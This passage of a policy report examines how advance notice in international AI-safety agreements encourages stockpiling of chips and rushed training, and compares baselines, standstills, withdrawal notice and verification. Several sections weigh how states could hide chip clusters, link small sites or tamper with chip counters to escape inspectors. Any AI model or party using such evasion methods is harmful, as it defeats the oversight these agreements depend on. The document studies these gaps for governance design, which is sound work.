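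Longer notice did not always produce a bigger rush. Gallium exports rose almost fivefold in a month because traders could ship metal within days. The weapons laboratories had 21 months' notice but could not multiply the number of tests, since each needed a deep shaft and a device ready to explode. Chips fall between these cases, because sellers can quickly ship what they have in stock but need months to make more.

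Buyers did not always build large reserves even when storage was cheap. American gallium users could have afforded a year's supply but held only ten weeks' worth, while Chinese companies spent billions of dollars on chips, which lose value much faster than gallium. Experience may explain the difference. By 2024 Chinese companies had lived through five years of American controls, whereas most buyers of Chinese minerals had never faced a serious cutoff.

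Outsiders could usually observe what people bought, produced or tested more easily than what they kept. The choice of baseline therefore matters, because it determines whether anyone has to measure a stock. Basing the CFC limit on 1986 levels required only records of a year's production and trade. It also removed the temptation to inflate the baseline. Unlike a stockpile, which runs out, an inflated baseline gives a country a larger allowance every year until the limit reaches zero.

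## Advance notice in AI safety agreements

An agreement to limit AI development for safety would probably give its parties time to prepare before the limits begin, and this advance notice would encourage stockpiling. The agreement could also require each party to give notice before training a large model or leaving the agreement, which would make it harder for one party to surprise the others.

### What a party can do while the others wait

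If governments announce that a cap on AI chips will start in a year, buyers can still legally buy chips during that year, and they have more reason to because they will soon be unable to get more. By contrast, a party that announces a training run must wait until the notice period ends to start it, and a party that announces its withdrawal must keep obeying the limits during that period.

Giving notice of training runs places little burden on developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four possible institutions for governing advanced AI and notes that only a few companies can carry out the largest runs. Each does so once or twice a year, and a run takes months. Belfield proposes that companies start by telling their government about a run in advance. Regulators could later ask for a risk assessment, and eventually require approval.

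A rival that hears of a planned training run might hurry its own, but it has less reason to do so if it can stop the run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, is the most detailed draft treaty that would let rivals do this. It would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve any training run of more than 10^22 operations before it starts.

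Nuclear treaties show what notice of withdrawal can achieve. A country that wants to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, and after talks with the United States it suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that it had only one day of notice left. By then it had expelled the inspectors, so other countries could no longer check what it was doing. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

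The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses, required six months' notice of withdrawal. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. It began building interceptor silos in Alaska within days, so it had clearly used the notice period to prepare. Russia had time to prepare too, and in May the two countries signed a new treaty reducing their nuclear weapons.

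A withdrawing party that keeps its AI chips could act very quickly once its notice period ends. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has written that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer operations than that to train. The MIRI draft therefore requires 12 months' notice, during which the withdrawing country must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines or permanently disable them.

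A government that wants to leave the agreement and race is unlikely to cooperate with this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing North Korea. They suggest stronger options, such as off-switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or keeping important data centers in third countries. These would work better than notice alone because they don't rely on the withdrawing party to disarm itself.

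### How the proposals treat start dates and existing chips

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A party would have to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each party would have to find its clusters, register them and put them in facilities that inspectors can monitor "within 120 days of the Agreement entering into force." It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

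The draft has no baseline date and no article on when it takes effect. Its training limits don't need a baseline because they are the same for everyone, like the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. But owners keep the chips they already have and may use them to run existing models. A government that expected the agreement could therefore buy chips beforehand and legally keep them all.

The draft also lets developers keep their existing models. It treats further training of these models as "post-training" and limits it to 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10^24 operations to train. A developer with a few months' warning could try to train another such model before the ban.

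Another proposal would make early purchases less useful by controlling chips after their sale. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button". As one part of it, each chip would have a license for a fixed number of operations, and after using them up it would stop or slow down until an authority renewed the license. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a firmware update could add this to existing chips fairly soon, but they rate that version's resistance to tampering as low. Owners could also refuse the update.

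Belfield is less worried about existing chips and argues that the most advanced ones are "hard to stockpile" because new generations soon make them obsolete. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would begin with a registry of chips, followed by audits and security features on the chips themselves. Members would not withhold advanced chips from countries outside the agreement on AI safeguards until the last phase, which would give those countries years of notice.

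Belfield is right that a stockpile loses value as better chips appear, but Huawei's experience with high-bandwidth memory shows that even an old component can support a year or more of production. An agreement could also slow this loss of value. The MIRI draft would ban research on more efficient chips, so chips bought just before the agreement would become outdated more slowly.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would keep a voluntary moratorium. Without verification, they argue, it would be "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. They prefer the threat of sabotage, which they think already exists, so nobody could rush to get ahead before it took effect. They would also track AI chips through licenses and have inspectors confirm the disposal of old ones, so that nobody could quietly resell them.

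### The case for giving notice

Supporters of a long notice period can point out that verification isn't ready. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If a cap had to wait for these meters, the notice period would last at least five and a half years.

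However, verification can begin with human inspectors. Under the MIRI draft, they would be stationed at data centers while better technology is developed, and owners would have to turn off any chips whose use the inspectors could not check. A country may dislike having foreign inspectors in its data centers but still prefer this to leaving its rival's chips unchecked for years.

Compliance also takes time, because some companies would have to move chips and legislatures would have to pass laws. A sudden ban could waste training runs already under way, just as a sudden ban on Huawei's chips would have left TSMC with half-finished products. Negotiators could exempt existing runs, but they would have to limit the exemption to runs that began before the talks. Otherwise, developers would start as many runs as they could before the agreement took effect.

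Bringing other countries into an agreement takes time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought that if China paused too, another country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The two governments therefore need each other's agreement before they start, but they could start without other countries and use the first year to bring them in.

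Arms control often begins with exchanges of information, and Scher and colleagues describe a similar path for AI. The United States and China would first track chips and make limited declarations, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits. This would let each side test whether the other tells the truth before giving anything up. But each step would also give notice that limits might follow, which makes trust harder to build. A government could take part in all the early steps while buying chips, and its record of cooperation would make its rival less suspicious.

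These arguments support giving notice of inspections and paperwork, but they give much less reason to let the parties keep acquiring chips or training larger models during the notice period.

### The case against

A developer with a year's notice might first train more. Suppose a company normally uses 30% of its chips for training and the rest to serve users. If it raises the training share to 60%, it can fit two years' worth of training into one. It may also cut safety tests to finish before the deadline.

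A developer that refused to join the rush would start the pause with weaker models than its rivals and might be unable to catch up legally, so even a developer that wants the pause has a reason to hurry. An early limit on the size of training runs would remove that reason if developers trusted one another to obey it.

Another danger is that a government could use the notice period to buy chips through intermediaries, as Huawei did with its logic dies, and leave them out of its declaration. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s by looking for buildings, power lines and heat. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

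The smaller sites are also slow. The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that each H100 runs at half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| H100s in a hidden site | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years |

A single site small enough to hide would therefore take years to train a model the size of today's best. Combining many small sites would be faster. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed between groups of chips a hundredfold with comparable results. A government that could hide 50 sites of 1,000 chips and link them efficiently could perform 10^26 operations in less than a month, but many more people would have to keep the secret.

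Even known chips could allow a fast breakout, meaning an attempt to build forbidden AI before other countries can stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a breakout might take a decade or more if governments destroyed the world's AI chips and shut down the factories that make them. They would still allow chip use for its benefits, and rely on monitoring and the threat of a response. Under that approach, having more chips at the start leaves other countries less time to respond to a breakout.

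### When chips pile up during a pause

A related objection is that a pause would end with a dangerous jump. Companies would keep buying chips to run existing models, and when the pause ended they could switch them all to training at once. If the supply kept growing 2.3-fold a year, as the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips did until 2024, a three-year pause would end with 12 times as much computing power as it began with.

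That figure is probably too high, since companies would buy fewer chips if they could no longer train large models. Without a pause, most of those chips would still exist, and developers would have been training on them all along. The pause doesn't increase the eventual amount of computing power, but it could compress several years of growth in training into a few months. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each new generation of models.

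Governments could prevent much of the jump by limiting production. The MIRI draft would let its governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". Al Ramiah and colleagues would also let governments adjust production quotas to account for stockpiles. A quota that only matched monthly losses would keep the total constant.

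A production cap would leave the factories in place, so output could rise quickly if the agreement failed. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins, builds up its chip industry with other members' help and then leaves. They would therefore approve chip sales between members by default but require the council's consensus for sales of chipmaking machines.

The pause could also end gradually. For example, the parties could agree in advance to at most double the limit on training runs each year, spreading a 12-fold jump over about three and a half years. This would work only if inspectors stayed after the pause, and governments might be tempted to send them home.

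### A cap that starts in 12 months

The following example, with invented figures, shows how the choice of baseline changes what the parties do. Two countries agree to cap the number of AI chips each may run, starting in 12 months. The leader has 10 million chips and the follower has 2 million. They consider three designs:

- A future baseline sets each country's limit at the number of chips it has when the cap starts.
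- A past baseline sets the limit at the number it had before anyone proposed the talks. Countries may still buy and use extra chips during the 12 months.
- A standstill freezes each country's stock on the day of the announcement, and inspectors arrive 12 months later.

An extra chip costs $25,000. It provides $10,000 worth of computing before the cap starts and, if its owner is allowed to keep running it, $20,000 worth afterwards. If the agreement collapses, computing becomes more valuable, and the chip provides $40,000 worth after the 12 months. Each country thinks the chance of collapse is 20% if its rival buys no extra chips and 40% if its rival stockpiles.

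With a future baseline and a rival that holds back, the expected gain from an extra chip is

$10,000 + 0.8 × $20,000 + 0.2 × $40,000 − $25,000 = $9,000

The table gives the results for all three designs. It separates hidden chips that stay in storage during the standstill from those a country secretly uses.

| Design | Gain per extra chip if the rival holds back | Gain if the rival stockpiles | Best response |
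|---|---|---|---|
| Future baseline | $9,000 | $13,000 | Buy as many as possible |
| Past baseline | −$7,000 | $1,000 | Do what the rival does |
| Standstill, chip stored | −$17,000 | −$9,000 | Buy none |
| Standstill, chip secretly used | $9,000 | $13,000 | Buy, unless the expected penalty is larger |

A future baseline makes both countries stockpile, whatever they expect of each other. It may also favor the country with better access to chips. If the leader can buy 6 million chips in 12 months and the follower only 600,000, the leader's advantage grows from 5:1 to about 6:1. A follower under export controls should therefore be wary of a future baseline, even though it would have a year to stockpile.

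If a country's limit is set from a past baseline, buying extra chips doesn't raise it, but the chips are still useful during the 12-month notice period and as insurance in case the agreement collapses. Each country will buy no extra chips if it trusts the other to do the same, but both will stockpile if either expects the other to. Reliable figures on chip sales could prevent this, because a country that can see its rival holding back has no reason to stockpile.

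The standstill gives the best result if hidden chips are too risky to use. If inspectors have a 25% chance of finding a secretly used chip, the penalty would have to be worth more than $36,000 per chip to deter a country whose rival obeys the standstill, and more than $52,000 if the rival is cheating. Inspectors who arrive after a year can still find chips, but they may be unable to find out how the chips were used in the meantime.

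None of the designs is neutral. Both the past baseline and the standstill preserve the leader's 5-to-1 advantage, so the follower might refuse to sign. The leader could offer the follower something in return, such as access to AI services or a higher limit in later years. That would be safer than letting the follower improve its position by stockpiling.

### Remedies and what they need from inspectors

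A past baseline requires good records. Negotiators could use manufacturers' and distributors' sales data, but smuggling leaves gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Counting those chips toward China's limit would reward smuggling, but excluding them would give China a reason to hide them. Counting them would probably be safer, since inspectors could then monitor them.

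Countries may also disagree about which assets existed on the baseline date. At the Washington naval conference of 1921, the American plan treated the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished and would have scrapped it. Japan had put the ship into service less than three weeks before the conference and insisted on keeping it. The final deal let Japan keep the ship. In return, the United States finished two battleships it would otherwise have scrapped, and Britain built two new ones. A similar dispute could arise over a data center that has its chips but not enough power to run them yet.

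A standstill needs less precision but has to be verified quickly. Inspectors could start with the largest sites, which hold most of the chips, while sellers stop deliveries. International law requires governments that have signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect. But governments could disagree about whether buying chips would defeat that purpose, so the agreement should list what the parties may not do before it takes effect.

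New buildings and deliveries are easier to check for than new training. Ansari explains that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms. Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to fool it. During a standstill, some inspectors would therefore have to work inside the data centers.

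Declarations of stock can help with any of these designs, but a country's incentive to lie depends on how the declarations are used. It may invent chips or count broken ones if a larger declared stock raises its limit, and it may leave some out if declaring chips only exposes them to monitoring. Inspectors would have to check that declared chips exist and work in the first case, and search for hidden chips in the second. Serial numbers and surprise visits would help with both. The MIRI draft also counts broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction, so a country can't account for missing chips by claiming they have failed.

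Phased caps would start with the largest clusters. An appendix to the MIRI draft suggests deadlines that nearly match the time a cluster would need to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. Officials would secure clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by day 10 and those of more than 100 by day 100. A cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days to reach the limit, and one of 100 would need 117. The largest clusters could reach it within hours, so inspectors would have to be in place before the agreement took effect.

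Scher and colleagues note that phasing gives governments more opportunity to hide chips. A country could split a large cluster into small ones to get a later deadline. The draft forbids this, but inspectors could enforce the rule only if they knew where the chips were at the start. Phasing therefore works best after countries have declared their stocks.

Limits on use would do the most to discourage stockpiling, because owning more chips would not entitle a party to train larger models. Inspectors might let owners run existing models on chips connected by cables too slow for large training runs. Better methods for training across slow connections would make this limit less effective. Withholding licenses could stop chips wherever they were, but a government might tamper with the chips. H100s already count their own operations, but Ansari considers the counters weak evidence against a determined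 cheat because their makers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering.

If an agreement only limited how chips were used, a party could break out by expelling inspectors and reconnecting its chips. Use limits therefore also need a production cap or a shared off-switch. The best combination is probably an immediate standstill on large training runs and chip deliveries, followed by a baseline set at a past date and then permanent limits on use. The parties could still have months to move chips and set up inspections. But if they announced the plan long before the standstill began, they would have time to stockpile chips first.

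### Why models and algorithms cannot be returned

A government that has bought too many chips can sell them, destroy them or switch them off while inspectors watch, but watching a developer delete a trained model doesn't prove that no copies remain. The model's file fits on ordinary storage drives, so the developer may have another copy. If the developer has published the model, thousands of other people may have copies too.

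An agreement can limit what people do with such a model. Large models need many chips to serve many users, so inspectors could restrict their use in data centers. The MIRI limit on further training would also make it harder to turn an old model into a much better one. But an owner could keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, and these could perform the permitted 10^23 operations in about 73 days. Inspectors would probably miss some small violations.

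Al Ramiah and colleagues describe model locking, in which chips encrypt a model during training and only an outside authority can release the key. This could prevent theft or unauthorized publication, but not misuse by the developer. Strong versions need new hardware that could take one to five years to develop, so model locking would not help with models trained in a rush before the agreement.

New algorithms are even harder to control, because researchers remember them. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes training more efficient and have officials interview researchers and track where they work. These measures might slow further discoveries but could not undo those made during the notice period. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a 12-month notice period, a training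 run of 10^24 operations would produce as capable a model as one of 3 × 10^24 would have at the start. Negotiators would have to set the limit lower to allow for this.

Rushing to train models before limits take effect is more dangerous than rushing to buy chips. Inspectors can deal with a surplus of chips months later, and chips wear out. A model capable enough to automate AI research could help its owner throughout a pause, even on a modest number of chips. Limits on training should therefore begin before limits on chips, even if the parties can at first verify the training limits only at the largest data centers.
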